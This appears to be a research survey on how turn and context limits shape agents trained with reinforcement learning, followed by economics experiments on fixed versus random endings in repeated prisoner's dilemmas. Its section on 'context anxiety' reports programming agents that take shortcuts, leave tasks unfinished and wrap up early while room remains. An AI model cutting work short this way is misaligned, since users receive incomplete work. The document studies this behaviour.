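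Averaged over the four tasks, both models and all three algorithms, BudgetMix improved on fixed-limit training as follows:

| Share of the full limit in the test | Average gain in Pass@8 |
|---|---|
| 25% | 7.5 points |
| 50% | 5.3 points |
| 75% | 4.0 points |
| 100% | 1.3 points |

At the full limit, BudgetMix scored higher in 22 of 24 comparisons and lost by no more than 0.3 points in the other two. This fits the told regime, where practice with short limits gives an agent no reason to hurry under long ones. A general habit of rushing would probably have lowered scores at the full limit, where retries are useful. The quality of individual actions stayed level or rose slightly during training, so the pressure to act well early may also have helped when turns were plentiful.

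The agents trained with a fixed limit also saw the number of remaining turns in their prompts, yet they performed poorly under shorter limits. This number added no information during training, because "two turns remaining" always came after eight completed turns in a ten-turn task. An agent could ignore it and count turns instead. Under a two-turn limit, the agent started with two turns remaining and none completed, a combination it had never seen. BudgetMix varies the numbers of completed and remaining turns separately, so the agent has to use both.

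Zhu and colleagues stated the limit in every agent's prompt, so their results do not separate the effect of varying the limit from the effect of stating it. A third group with sampled but unstated limits would show the difference. In a ten-turn task, the chance that an ongoing episode reaches its limit would rise from 10% after the first turn to 100% after the tenth. These agents should try to finish early in every episode, including those with all ten turns.

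The researchers also tested whether rewards for individual steps could replace varied limits. In FrozenLake, GiGPO and rewards calculated from the best possible continuation made performance steadier across limits. GiGPO's step-level comparison uses a discount of 0.95 per step, which favours early success and may explain part of the improvement. In BFCL, where nobody can calculate the best continuation exactly, GiGPO and PPO did about as well as GRPO at short limits.

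### Hurrying near a misjudged limit

An agent can also hurry when its limit is still far away. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes this behaviour in a programming agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. As the model approached what it estimated to be the end of its context window (the maximum amount of text it can process at once), it summarised its progress and settled on fixes more quickly. It sometimes took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished even though it had plenty of room. Cognition called this "context anxiety" and found that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left.

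Instructions at the start of the prompt did not stop the behaviour, so the company added reminders at the end. It then found a simpler remedy. When it switched on a context window of one million tokens but capped use at 200,000, the model worked normally. This suggests that the model was responding to its apparent limit and not to the amount of text it had already processed.

But Devin, the programming agent, is Cognition's own product, and the company gives no figures or controlled comparison for this behaviour. It is also unclear what in training causes it. Lai and colleagues found that a model can learn to hurry when unfinished work earns nothing, and a model that estimated the limit poorly would hurry too early. Training on examples of agents that tidy up before a handover could teach the same behaviour without any such limit.

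Anthropic reports the same problem in its own programming agents. It first tried compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the history with a summary and lets the same agent continue. Compaction alone was not enough for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the engineers had to start a fresh agent with an empty context and give it notes on the state of the work. The behaviour had "largely" disappeared in the next model they used, Claude Opus 4.5, so they dropped these resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes it as "gone" in the same model. Neither account explains what changed in training or gives a measured rate.

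### Later measurements of "context anxiety"

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) looked for the behaviour in six models that attempted the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, so twelve disks require 4,095 moves. A panel of language models judged whether each attempt contained statements such as "exceeds my capacity". The study counts a failure as anxiety-driven if the model makes such a statement and gives up.

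| Model | Share of failures counted as anxiety-driven |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Sonnet 4.5, the model that gave rise to the term, has one of the lowest shares. Saying that a puzzle is too long may be a different behaviour from hurrying to finish a programming task. The study also finds that, after adjusting for the model and the number of disks, correct answers with a statement of worry were 54% longer than those without one, whereas hurrying would have made them shorter.

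Igbinedion and colleagues attribute the worry to overestimates of the tokens needed. After each attempt, they asked the model for an estimate and divided it by the number of tokens the model had used. The estimates were 24% higher than the number used in attempts with stated worry and 19% lower in the others. But a model that gives up early uses few tokens. If it then estimates what a full solution would have required, the ratio will be high even if the estimate is accurate. The estimate also comes after the decision to give up, which makes it hard to establish a cause.

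Training can change the behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, on successful attempts that contained no stated worry. They trained it on puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested it on odd ones. With five disks, the rate of detected worry fell from 28% to 12% and accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.3%. A control model trained on all successful attempts, including those with stated worry, reached only 46.7% accuracy. The rise in accuracy was only two more puzzles out of 30, so the control model's drop is stronger evidence that the choice of examples matters. These results don't show how the original models acquired the habit.

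Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, tested newer models that could decide when to compact their history. An indicator showed them how much of their context budget they had used, and a warning appeared near the limit. These conditions belong to the told regime, so a hidden limit can't explain an early response.

The usual prompt included an instruction to consider compacting only after using 85% of the budget. Without it, several models compacted much earlier. With a budget of 128,000 tokens, Kimi K3 typically first compacted at 29% of the budget instead of about 84%, and Claude Opus 5.5 at 16%. With a budget of 256,000, DeepSeek V4 Pro first compacted at 40% instead of 83%. GPT-6.1 Sol changed less. At budgets of 128,000 tokens and above, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower without the instruction than when the surrounding software did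 the compacting. The other two models showed no comparable loss.

With the instruction in place and a budget of 64,000 tokens, Opus 5.5 usually responded to the first warning by answering, whereas the other three models mostly compacted their history and continued. Cognition described similar wrapping-up, but here the warning was accurate, and finishing can be sensible for a model that rarely uses the compaction tool. Devoto and colleagues note that Kimi K3 was trained with penalties for very long attempts and suggest that this may have taught it to save tokens, but they did not test the idea.

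### Measuring patience instead of accuracy

The point at which a model first compacts its history is a closer measure of patience than accuracy is, because the model makes that choice while it still has room. But early compaction doesn't necessarily show impatience, since a model may shorten its history so that it can keep working. The training studies by Qi and Zhu and their colleagues measure accuracy under a limit, which mixes patience with skill. A model may answer early because it gives later reward little weight, or because it has learned that more thinking won't improve its answer.

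A direct test would offer rewards that require no skill. On any turn, the model could take 1 point and stop, or continue for two more turns and receive 1.4 points if the episode lasted that long. The experimenter would train separate copies of a model on different distributions of turn limits, all with γ = 1, then make the same offer on different turns.

Suppose a model can take 1 point now or wait two turns for 1.4 points, which it receives only if the episode lasts that long. If limits from 1 to 10 turns are equally likely and the prompt does not state the limit, the chance of lasting two more turns is 80% on turn 1 and 67% on turn 5. The later reward is therefore worth an average of 1.12 points on turn 1 and 0.93 on turn 5, so the model should wait early in the episode and take the 1 point later on. With geometric limits that have the same average, 5.5 turns, the later reward is worth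 0.94 points on every turn, so the model should never wait. If the prompt states the limit, the model should wait whenever at least two turns remain after the current one, whichever distribution it trained on.

The experimenter could test whether a model is acting on an inferred limit by changing the limit the prompt suggests while keeping the real limit and the history the same. Cognition's remedy with the larger context window was an informal version of this test. If the model's choices changed with the suggested limit, the experimenter could ask it how many turns it had left. A model that gave the right number and still took the single point would be impatient, but one that gave too low a number might only be counting badly.

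## What does a gradually rising length limit teach?

BudgetMix keeps the same mix of turn limits throughout training, whereas a length curriculum usually starts with short episodes and allows longer ones later. At any point in a curriculum, all episodes have the same limit, so the risk of being cut off is all at that turn. An agent may keep habits it learned under a shorter limit after the limit rises, when they no longer help.

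### Why designers start with short episodes

A weak agent seldom makes good use of extra turns. Suppose that, of 100 early attempts at a task, 20 succeed at turn 5, another 2 succeed at turn 15, and the rest never succeed. With a limit of 5 turns, the attempts take 500 turns, or 25 per success. With a limit of 15, they take 1,300 turns, or 59 per success. Later, when 40 of 100 attempts succeed at turn 5 and another 40 at turn 15, the two limits require nearly the same number of turns per success (12.5 and 13.8), and only the longer one lets the agent practise tasks that need 15 turns.

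Raising the turn limit slows training considerably when every turn involves a search or a web page. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to answer research questions by searching the web and inspecting images. Each training step requires 512 attempts. With a limit of 25 turns, collecting them took 14.8 minutes on average. After the limit rose to 50 and then 75 turns, it took 25.3 minutes on average and 36.2 at the peak. At every training step, failed attempts used more tool calls on average than successful ones, so much of this time went to searches in failed attempts.

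### A schedule fixed in advance

Long limits can also make training unstable. In *AgentGym-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared fixed limits of 5 and 10 turns on Deep Search, a set of questions that an agent answers with a search engine. With 10 turns, the agent earned more reward at first, but its performance soon collapsed. With 5 turns, learning was stable and then levelled off. The paper attributes the collapse to noisy returns, difficulty in working out which actions earned the reward, and overfitting to spurious behaviour, but these causes can't be separated using the training curves.

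Their remedy, ScalingInter-RL, divides training into phases with limits h₁ < h₂ < … < hₙ. After a set number of training steps, the limit rises by an increment δ:

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + δ

The researchers chose when to raise the limit based on the planned length of training and did not tune this timing extensively. On Deep Search, the rising limit avoided the collapse and ended with more reward than either fixed limit.

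They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on five kinds of task, with and without the curriculum. The table gives success rates in percent:

| Task | Untrained | Ordinary training | Rising limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (using websites) | 9.8 | 22.0 | 26.0 |
| Deep Search | 18.8 | 34.0 | 38.3 |
| TextCraft (a crafting game) | 42.0 | 89.0 | 91.0 |
| BabyAI (moving through a grid world) | 66.7 | 92.2 | 96.7 |
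| SciWorld (simulated experiments) | 1.5 | 50.5 | 57.0 |

The curriculum helped on all five, but reinforcement learning itself accounts for most of the improvement. The rising limit added between 2 and 6.5 points. On WebArena, which had 50 test tasks, its four points amount to two tasks. (The paper's text gives 16% for ordinary training on WebArena, but the scores on the separate websites add up to the 22% in the table.)

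### A limit that follows the agent's successes

A preset schedule keeps raising the limit even if extra turns have stopped helping. To find the point where they stop helping, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Horizon*, trained separate models with fixed limits from 10 to 80 turns. On AppWorld, where an agent carries out errands across simulated phone apps, the best-of-eight success rate rose from about 17% with a limit of 10 turns to about 60% with a limit of 30. Limits from 30 to 60 turns gave similar results. On BFCL, the tool-calling benchmark, results levelled off at about 20 turns.

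Their controller tries to keep the limit within this plateau. After each training step, it does the following:

1. It stores the lengths of the 100 most recent successful attempts.
2. It finds the 90th percentile, the length that nine in ten of these successes did not exceed.
3. It adds 10 turns of headroom to get a target.
4. It moves the current limit a tenth of the way to the target, within bounds of 5 and 50 turns.

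If the limit is 20 turns and the 90th percentile is 18, the target is 28 and the new limit is 20.8. If the agent later solves the same tasks faster and the percentile drops to 8, the target is 18 and the limit falls. In tests, the limit settled inside the plateau whether it started at 10 or 50 turns.

This makes the limit depend on the agent's behaviour. No successful attempt can be longer than the limit that applied to it, so without headroom the limit could never rise above its starting value. In an experiment without headroom, the limit fell from 15 turns to about 7, and success on AppWorld was 15.4%, compared with 39.5% with headroom. A milder form of this feedback could reinforce haste. If an agent starts to answer early and still succeeds on easy tasks, its recorded successes become shorter, the limit drops, and answering early becomes more necessary.

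The amount of headroom strongly affected success on AppWorld, which was 12.1% with 5 turns of headroom, 39.5% with 10, 25.9% with 15 and 33.1% with 20. The 27-point rise from 5 to 10 turns is much larger than the standard deviations across seeds in the main comparison, which were between about 2 and 5 points. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe the gaps between neighbouring settings as comparable to the variation between random seeds. The designer still has to choose the headroom carefully, even though there is no longer a schedule to choose.

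The main comparison includes TTI, an earlier method that raises the limit in stages, and a linear version of ScalingInter. The table shows the average success rate, in percent, for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters:

| Limit in training | AppWorld, 7B | BFCL, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15 | 21.5 | 66.9 | 56.6 | 68.8 |
| Fixed at 50 | 31.1 | 60.4 | 65.8 | 64.1 |
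| TTI: 15, 20, 30, then 50 | 37.3 | 55.8 | 60.1 | 70.5 |
| Linear, from 10 to 50 | 36.2 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 70.2 |
| Elastic Horizon | 39.5 | 71.6 | 77.9 | 73.6 |

Elastic Horizon had the best score in every column. With the smaller model, its lead over TTI on AppWorld was 2.2 points, less than the standard deviation of either method over three seeds. The ten-point lead with the larger model comes from a single run. The controller also reduced computation in the middle of training on AppWorld, where the larger model used 25% fewer tokens per step than with a fixed limit of 50.

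The linear schedule is a weak baseline in one respect, because it gives the agent almost no practice with the full limit. It adds 0.2 turns per training step and reaches 50 turns at step 200, the last step of training, whereas under TTI the agent trains at the full limit for 50 steps. Any haste learned from the short limits would also have had little time to wear off under the linear schedule.

### Rising limits in long research tasks

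Tai and colleagues limited episodes to 25 turns for training steps 1 to 5, 50 turns for steps 6 to 15, and 75 turns for steps 16 to 25. The average number of tool calls rose from 14.3 in the first five steps to 21.7 in the last five. Accuracy on BrowseComp-V³, a benchmark of visual browsing questions, also improved during training and reached 42.3%.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from the curriculum. During the first five steps, a stronger model also guided the agent by scoring the agent's tokens. Later, the agent's behaviour became too uniform and progress stalled, so the researchers restarted from step 20 with a lower learning rate and a bonus for varied choices. The last five steps therefore combine the 75-turn limit with a different objective.

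For contrast, the researchers started another run with a limit of 75 turns from the beginning. Its accuracy was at first close to that of a run with 25 turns, then declined. The decline could have come from too much guidance rather than too many turns, because this run kept the stronger model's guidance throughout, and the 25-turn run also declined when guidance continued past step 5. The early results are more useful, and they suggest that 50 extra turns brought little benefit to an agent early in training.

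### Lengthening when behaviour settles

In *Adaptive Episode Length Adjustment for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yoo, Shin and colleagues (2025) apply a rising limit to teams of agents. They focus on dead ends, states from which the team can no longer reach its goal. If a team has a 10% chance of entering a dead end at each step, it spends about 59% of its time outside dead ends in 10-step episodes, but only about 18% in 50-step episodes. For the same amount of data, shorter episodes therefore give the team more experience of states from which it can still reach its goal.

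The paper proves this in general, but the argument can't determine how long episodes should be, since one-step episodes would contain the fewest dead ends. The method, AELA, therefore starts with a short limit and tracks the entropy of the agents' choices, a measure of how evenly they spread their preferences across the available actions. Entropy falls as behaviour settles. AELA fits a line to recent entropy values and, if the line slopes down, adds one step to the limit, up to the task's normal length.

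Yoo and colleagues added AELA to two standard methods for training teams, VDN and QMIX, and ran each combination five times. On easy battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, all versions won nearly every game, but those with AELA learned faster. In two hard battles, QMIX alone almost never won, while QMIX with AELA won significantly more often. AELA also sped up learning in a hunting game where a predator loses points for catching prey alone, but when the penalty was 4 points, QMIX failed with or without AELA.

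In recordings of one hard battle, the team trained with AELA sent a few units to lure some of the enemies away, defeated the rest, and then fought the lured group. Under QMIX alone, one unit wandered off without drawing any enemies after it, the others died, and the game continued from step 38 with no chance of a win. QMIX's final policies also tended to produce longer test episodes than AELA's. AELA's shorter episodes aren't evidence of impatience here, because a team can finish early by winning quickly as well as by merely hurrying.

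### Pooled hazard and current hazard

Suppose a designer trains an agent with a limit of 5 turns, then 10, then 15, with 100 episodes in each phase. Every episode runs to its limit. Someone who looks only at the 300 recorded lengths would calculate these hazards:

| Turn | Episodes that reach it | Episodes that end after it | Pooled hazard | Hazard in the last phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300 | 100 | 1/3 | 0 |
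| 10 | 200 | 100 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 15 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |

The pooled lengths look random, although none of them was set by chance. Their distribution also depends on how "equal phases" is defined. If each phase contained the same number of turns, there would be three times as many 5-turn episodes as 15-turn ones, and the pooled hazard at turn 5 would be 6/11, or about 55%.

An agent that gets the earlier offer at turn 5 can take 1 point and stop, or wait two turns and get 1.4 points if the episode lasts that long. It should take the point in the first phase, when waiting earns nothing, and wait in the second and third. A designer could instead draw the limit at random from 5, 10 and 15 in every episode without telling the agent. The chance of getting past turn 5 would then be two-thirds, so waiting would be worth 0.93 points on average and the agent should take the point throughout training.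 The two designs can produce identical records of episode lengths, but taking the point at turn 5 at the end of training is a mistake only under the rising limit.

Which hazard the agent learns from depends partly on the algorithm. GRPO updates the model from fresh attempts, so in the last phase none of its data contain an ending at turn 5. An algorithm that kept all 300 episodes in a replay buffer and treated each cutoff as a true end would still be training on the pooled hazard in the last phase, with a third of the episodes that reached turn 5 appearing to end there. AELA uses a replay buffer, and the published algorithm does not record whether an ending was a temporary cutoff or a true end. Partial-episode bootstrapping would remove the effect.

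### How haste could outlast the short limit

Even without a replay buffer, the agent starts each phase with the policy it learned in the previous one. If it always took the point at turn 5 in the first phase, it has to try waiting before it can learn that waiting earns more reward in the new phase.

If the agent waits in 5% of attempts after the first phase, and GRPO compares attempts in groups of eight, about 34% of groups contain at least one attempt that waits. That attempt earns 1.4 points, which is above the group's average, so training makes waiting more likely. If the agent waits in only 0.1% of attempts, fewer than 1% of groups contain such an attempt. In all the other groups, every attempt earns 1 point, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. How long the agent keeps rushing therefore depends on how rarely it was waiting when the limit rose. AELA's rule may help,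 because it lengthens episodes as soon as behaviour begins to settle.

The later phases also correct haste only where it reduces reward. If a quick answer at turn 5 is right as often as a slower one, training with γ = 1 does not push the agent to slow down. The agent could then answer too quickly on a later task where more work would have improved the answer.

Telling the agent how many turns remain should make the change easier to learn, but it may not be enough. Within each phase, the agent could ignore this number, as the agents that Zhu and colleagues trained with a fixed limit apparently did. After five turns, it would see "5 completed, 0 remaining" in an earlier phase and "5 completed, 10 remaining" in the last phase. It has to respond to the number of turns remaining rather than the number completed.

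### Efficiency instead of haste

The opposing view is that short limits teach an agent to work efficiently, and that the later phases remove any tendency to stop too soon. An agent with 5 turns has to choose good searches and avoid detours, and these skills remain useful when it has 15. BudgetMix gives this view some support, because practice with short limits slightly improved results at the full limit.

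The curriculum studies offer further but inconclusive evidence. The agent of Tai and colleagues made more tool calls after the limit rose, so it did not simply keep its original pace. It also scored 42.3% on BrowseComp-V³ with 75 turns and 35.7% with 50, which suggests it used the additional turns productively. But the lower score comes from a formal evaluation that blocked pages containing answers, which may explain part of the gap. The reward also subtracts 0.1 from a failed attempt with fewer than three tool calls, which discourages giving up immediately. Even in the last five training steps, the average attempt used only 21.7 calls, fewer than the 25 turns allowed at the start.

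Xi and colleagues found that every model they compared did better when allowed more turns in testing. Their case studies include agents that continued too long and agents that stopped too early. In a web task, a trained agent reached the right page and then clicked, hovered and scrolled to no purpose. In a simulated biology task, an agent stopped after examining one animal's egg when it should have compared all the animals. Without matching cases from agents trained under a constant limit, we can't tell whether the curriculum caused either error.

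Overall success rates can't show whether a rising limit taught an agent efficiency or haste, because it can learn both. Suppose 60 of 100 tasks take 5 turns and 40 take 12. An agent trained with a rising limit solves 57 of the short tasks but only 8 of the long ones, because it often guesses at turn 5. An agent trained with a fixed 15-turn limit solves 45 short tasks and 16 long ones. The first agent solves more tasks in total, 65 to 61, although it is worse on the tasks that require patience.

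### A test for leftover haste

The four curriculum studies mainly report success rates, rewards, episode lengths and costs. To look for leftover haste, an experimenter would have to compare agents' choices in the same situation. The comparison needs three agents with the same starting model, reward and total number of training turns:

- The curriculum agent trains with limits of 5, 10 and 15 turns, in that order.
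- The constant-limit agent always trains with 15 turns.
- The shuffled agent trains with the same limits as the curriculum agent, but in random order and with the current limit stated in the prompt.

The shuffled agent shows whether an effect comes from the order of the limits or just from practice with short ones. This agent should see its limit, because otherwise it would have a good reason to hurry. The other two agents should see theirs as well.

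After training, the experimenter gives all three agents the same history up to a given turn, states a limit of 15, and offers 1 point now or 1.4 points two turns later. The histories should come from all three agents' attempts, so that no agent benefits from more familiar situations. With this limit, every agent should wait at any turn up to 13.

The turns at which the curriculum agent fails to wait would show where the habit came from. A reward two turns away was out of reach at turns 4 and 5 under the limit of 5, and at turns 9 and 10 under the limit of 10. If the agent's haste is left over from those limits, it should take the single point more often at these four turns than at turns 3 or 7. If it takes the point equally often at every turn, a general preference for finishing early is more likely. If it waits as reliably as the constant-limit agent, the later phases have removed the habit,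 at least for this kind of choice.

The experimenter can then state a limit of 30 turns and repeat the offer at turns 14, 15 and 20. In the last phase of training, taking the point at turns 14 and 15 was correct for both the curriculum agent and the constant-limit agent, and neither ever reached turn 20. But the limit rose twice during the curriculum agent's training. If that agent has learned to rely on the number of turns remaining, it should wait more often than the constant-limit agent. If it still relies on the number of turns completed, both agents should take the point at turns 14 and 15.

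Extending the last phase would test whether later training overwrites haste. The experimenter could save copies of the curriculum agent throughout that phase and make the offers to each copy. If later training does overwrite haste, the excess of early choices at turns 4, 5, 9 and 10 should shrink from one copy to the next. If the agent almost never tried waiting anymore, the excess would stay about the same even while the overall success rate kept rising.

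## Does a random end sustain cooperation in repeated games?

When two agents meet repeatedly, each can punish the other for past behaviour. An agent that cheats now may lose its partner's help in every later round, but this threat works only if there are later rounds. The rule that ends the game therefore affects both how the partner behaves and how much later reward counts. Economists have compared fixed and random endings in such games, mostly with students as players.

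### How a known last round undoes cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate (R, the reward) and 1 point if both defect (P, the punishment). If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points (T, the temptation) and the cooperator gets none (S, the sucker's payoff). Defecting earns a player more points whatever the other does, yet both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

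Now suppose the same two players meet for exactly ten rounds and both know it. If they cooperated throughout, each would earn 30 points. But in round 10, neither has any later reward to lose, so both defect. In round 9, both know they will defect in round 10 whatever they do now, so cooperating can't earn them anything later and they defect again. The same argument applies to round 8 and every round before it. This is called backward unravelling, and it leaves each player with 10 points.

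A single agent that exploits an approaching end, such as the robot that overdrives its motor, changes its behaviour only near that end. With two players, the loss of cooperation spreads back to the first round because each player expects the other to exploit the end too.

### Why a hidden end can unravel too

Backward induction works even if players don't know the exact length of the game. Bruttel, Felgendreher and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic ignorance in repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments*, note that a finite upper limit known to both players is enough. Suppose lengths are uniform from 1 to 199 rounds. Players who reach round 199 know that it is the last, so they defect. In round 198, they have a 50% chance of playing another round, but both would defect in that round anyway, so neither can be punished for defecting now. The same reasoning then applies to round 197, and so on back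 to round 1.

A cap on geometric lengths has the same effect in theory, no matter how rarely games reach it. With a 1% chance of ending after each round and a cap of 1,000, only about 44 games in a million get that far. Defecting against a cooperator in round 1,000 gains a player 2 points, but so few games reach that round that the average gain is less than 0.0001 points per game. For cooperation to unravel from there, each player must be sure that the other will follow the argument back through all the earlier rounds. Bruttel and colleagues point out that the depth of mutual knowledge this requires ("I know that you know that I know…") grows in line with the maximum number of rounds. Real players could easily fail to reason through so many steps, especially when defecting in the last round gains them so little on average.

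The argument also fails if the maximum isn't common knowledge. In *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012), Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke told one player the true number of rounds and the other a number that was five too low. Neither knew who had the true number. A player told "10" knows that the game will end after round 10 or round 15. If it is 15, the partner was told "15" and has to consider 20 possible, and a partner told "20" would have to consider 25. Both players know that the game is finite, but they have no commonly known last round from which cooperation can unravel. Joint cooperation until the second-last round is then an equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone, and so is constant defection. In the experiment, many players kept cooperating after the round they had been told.

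### When the threat of defection is enough

Without a maximum, cooperation can survive if the players expect enough further rounds. Suppose both players follow a "grim" strategy: they cooperate until someone defects, then defect for the rest of the game. Let m(h) again be the expected number of rounds left at round h, including the current one. A player who keeps cooperating earns R in each of them, for an expected total of R × m(h). A player who defects earns T now and P in every later round, or T + P × [m(h) − 1]. Cooperating is at least as good when

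m(h) − 1 ≥ (T − R)/(R − P)

The left-hand side is the expected number of further rounds. The right-hand side, which can be called the temptation ratio, is the one-off gain from defecting divided by the loss in each later round. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, it is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, so cooperation can be sustained only if the players expect at least one further round.

If the game continues with probability δ after every round, the expected number of further rounds is δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation can be sustained if this number is at least the temptation ratio g, which is equivalent to δ ≥ g/(1 + g). *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of laboratory experiments, uses this second form. If g = 1, for example, δ must be at least 0.5.

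The condition must hold in every round where the players are to cooperate. Uniform lengths from 1 to 199 satisfy it in round 1, with 99 expected further rounds, but fail it in round 198. Players who expect defection in that round have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to round 1. Cooperation also unravels without a maximum length if the hazard rises until the expected number of further rounds stays too low.

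The condition is hardest to meet at the start when the hazard falls over time. Suppose each game has its own stopping probability, drawn from a Beta(2, 1) distribution, which favours high values. The average game then lasts two rounds, and the expected number of further rounds at round h is h. If P is 2 instead of 1, the temptation ratio is 2, so the condition fails in round 1 and holds from round 2 onwards. Two players can't sustain cooperation in round 1, but they can start to cooperate in round 2 if the game gets that far. With a constant 50% chance of stopping, the average length is the same, but the players always expect only one further round, so they can never sustain cooperation. This may help explain the experiment in which random endings reduced cooperation only when the chance of termination fell over time and games averaged two decisions, because if most of those games ended early,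 the players mostly faced the rounds where the threat was weakest.

### The same expected length with and without a last round

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) tested whether people respond to the absence of a known last round or only to longer games. The 390 participants, all students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played for money on computers. In half the sessions, one student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game continued, which it did with probability 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, games lasted exactly two or four rounds, to match the average lengths under the die. Each student played up to ten games of each type and never met the same partner in more than one game.

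The table shows the percentage of players who cooperated, from their fourth game onwards:

| Ending rule | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, two rounds on average | 30.9 | 26.1 | 19.9 | 12.5 |
| Fixed at two rounds | 13.3 | 6.9 | – | – |
| Random, four rounds on average | 46.2 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 34.6 |
| Fixed at four rounds | 34.6 | 21.6 | 19.0 | 10.6 |

In round 1, players under both rules could expect the same number of further rounds, yet they cooperated more when the end was random. In the last round of the fixed games, cooperation fell to roughly the 9% to 10% seen in single-round games. The gap widened as players gained experience, with cooperation in two-round games falling from 20% in the first game to 7% in the tenth, while under the 3/4 rule it was 40% in the first and 46% in the tenth.

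Dal Bó also tested the cooperation condition with two sets of payoffs, both with T = 100 and S = 10. The first had R = 65 and P = 35, for a temptation ratio of 1.17, and the second had R = 75 and P = 45, for a ratio of 0.83. With a continuation probability of 1/2, players expect one further round, which is enough to meet the condition only for the second set. Both players cooperated in 3.2% of rounds with the first set and 18.8% with the second. With a probability of 3/4, they expect three further rounds, which is enough for both sets, and the figures were much closer, at 20.7% and 25.6%. The students responded to a small change in the payoffs roughly as the theory predicts, but even where the condition held, both players cooperated in only a minority of rounds.

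### How much does experience matter?

Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, found no significant difference in average cooperation between four rules for ending the game. They had 80 students play in fixed pairs, ten pairs under each rule. All pairs played at least 22 rounds. The first group knew that the game would end after round 22, and the second was told only that it would last at least 22 rounds. In the third and fourth groups, the game continued after round 22 with probabilities of 1/6 and 5/6, respectively.

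Over the first 22 rounds, the cooperation rate was 41.8% with a known end, 51.1% with an unknown end, 60.0% with the low continuation probability and 61.3% with the high one. The experiment was too small to establish the gap of nearly 20 points between the lowest and highest rates, though a gap that size could be important. Pairs under the same rule differed greatly. With a known end, one pair cooperated in all 44 of its choices and another in only one.

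The theory has more trouble explaining why the last two groups behaved similarly. With these payoffs, the temptation ratio is 200/450, or 0.44. After round 22, players expect five more rounds under the high probability but only 0.2 under the low one, which is below the ratio. Cooperation under the low probability should therefore have unraveled from round 22 back to round 1, even though players in round 1 were certain of 21 more rounds, but it did not. Normann and Wallace's *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma* (2011), a later version of the study, confirms the result for averages and suggests that people need to play several repeated games before they take backward reasoning into account.

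The evidence that Dal Bó and Fréchette collected supports this explanation. They pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices, and estimated how first-round cooperation depends on the continuation probability. The table shows their estimates for a game with a temptation ratio of 0.5:

| Games played, including the current one | Cooperation with a 10.5% chance of another round | Cooperation with an 89.5% chance |
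|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 62% |
| 7 | 30% | 69% |
| 15 | 20% | 81% |

The ending rule makes a difference of only about 14 points in the first game but 61 points by the fifteenth, mostly because players learn to defect when another round is unlikely. An experiment in which each pair plays one long game, like Normann and Wallace's, can therefore easily miss the effect. About two-thirds of the pooled choices come from experiments that Dal Bó or Fréchette helped to run, but they report that the main results also hold in the other data. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) describes one of their experiments, in which each participant played between 23 and 77 repeated games. It reports that cooperation fell to low levels with experience wherever the theory ruled it out.

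Where theory allows cooperation, it may still fail. In their seventh game, players cooperated in 49% of first rounds when the condition held and in 14% when it did not. One reason is that the condition assumes a partner who will cooperate. Someone who isn't sure of this also has to consider the loss from cooperating alone, P − S. If the partner is equally likely to play the grim strategy or to defect every time, the expected number of further rounds must be at least

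(T − R)/(R − P) + (P − S)/(R − P)

For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the stricter condition requires an average of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 further rounds, or a continuation probability of 0.6 instead of 0.5. In the first round of their seventh game, 56% of players cooperated when this condition held and 16% when it did not. Cooperation still varied widely among the treatments that met it. A designer who wants cooperation should therefore choose a continuation probability well above the minimum.

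### When players can react within a second

*Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2015) found the opposite of Dal Bó's result in a much faster game. Players could switch between cooperating and defecting every 0.16 seconds. Each earned 1 point per second if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 2 points per second and the cooperator lost 2. Games lasted 20 or 60 seconds, either exactly or on average, and each student played 23 of them, always with a new partner.

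| Duration | Cooperation with a fixed end | Cooperation with a random end |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 65.5% | 66.9% |
| 20 seconds | 63.3% | 52.3% |

The ending rule made no significant difference in the long games, but in the short ones a fixed end led to more cooperation. Under a fixed end, cooperation collapsed in the last few seconds, though pairs postponed this collapse as they gained experience. In the short games, they stopped cooperating on average 7.4 seconds before the end in their first six games, but only 3.8 seconds before it in their last five. In the long games, this gap shrank from 17.7 to 7.1 seconds. In experiments with separate rounds, by contrast, players usually learn to defect earlier.

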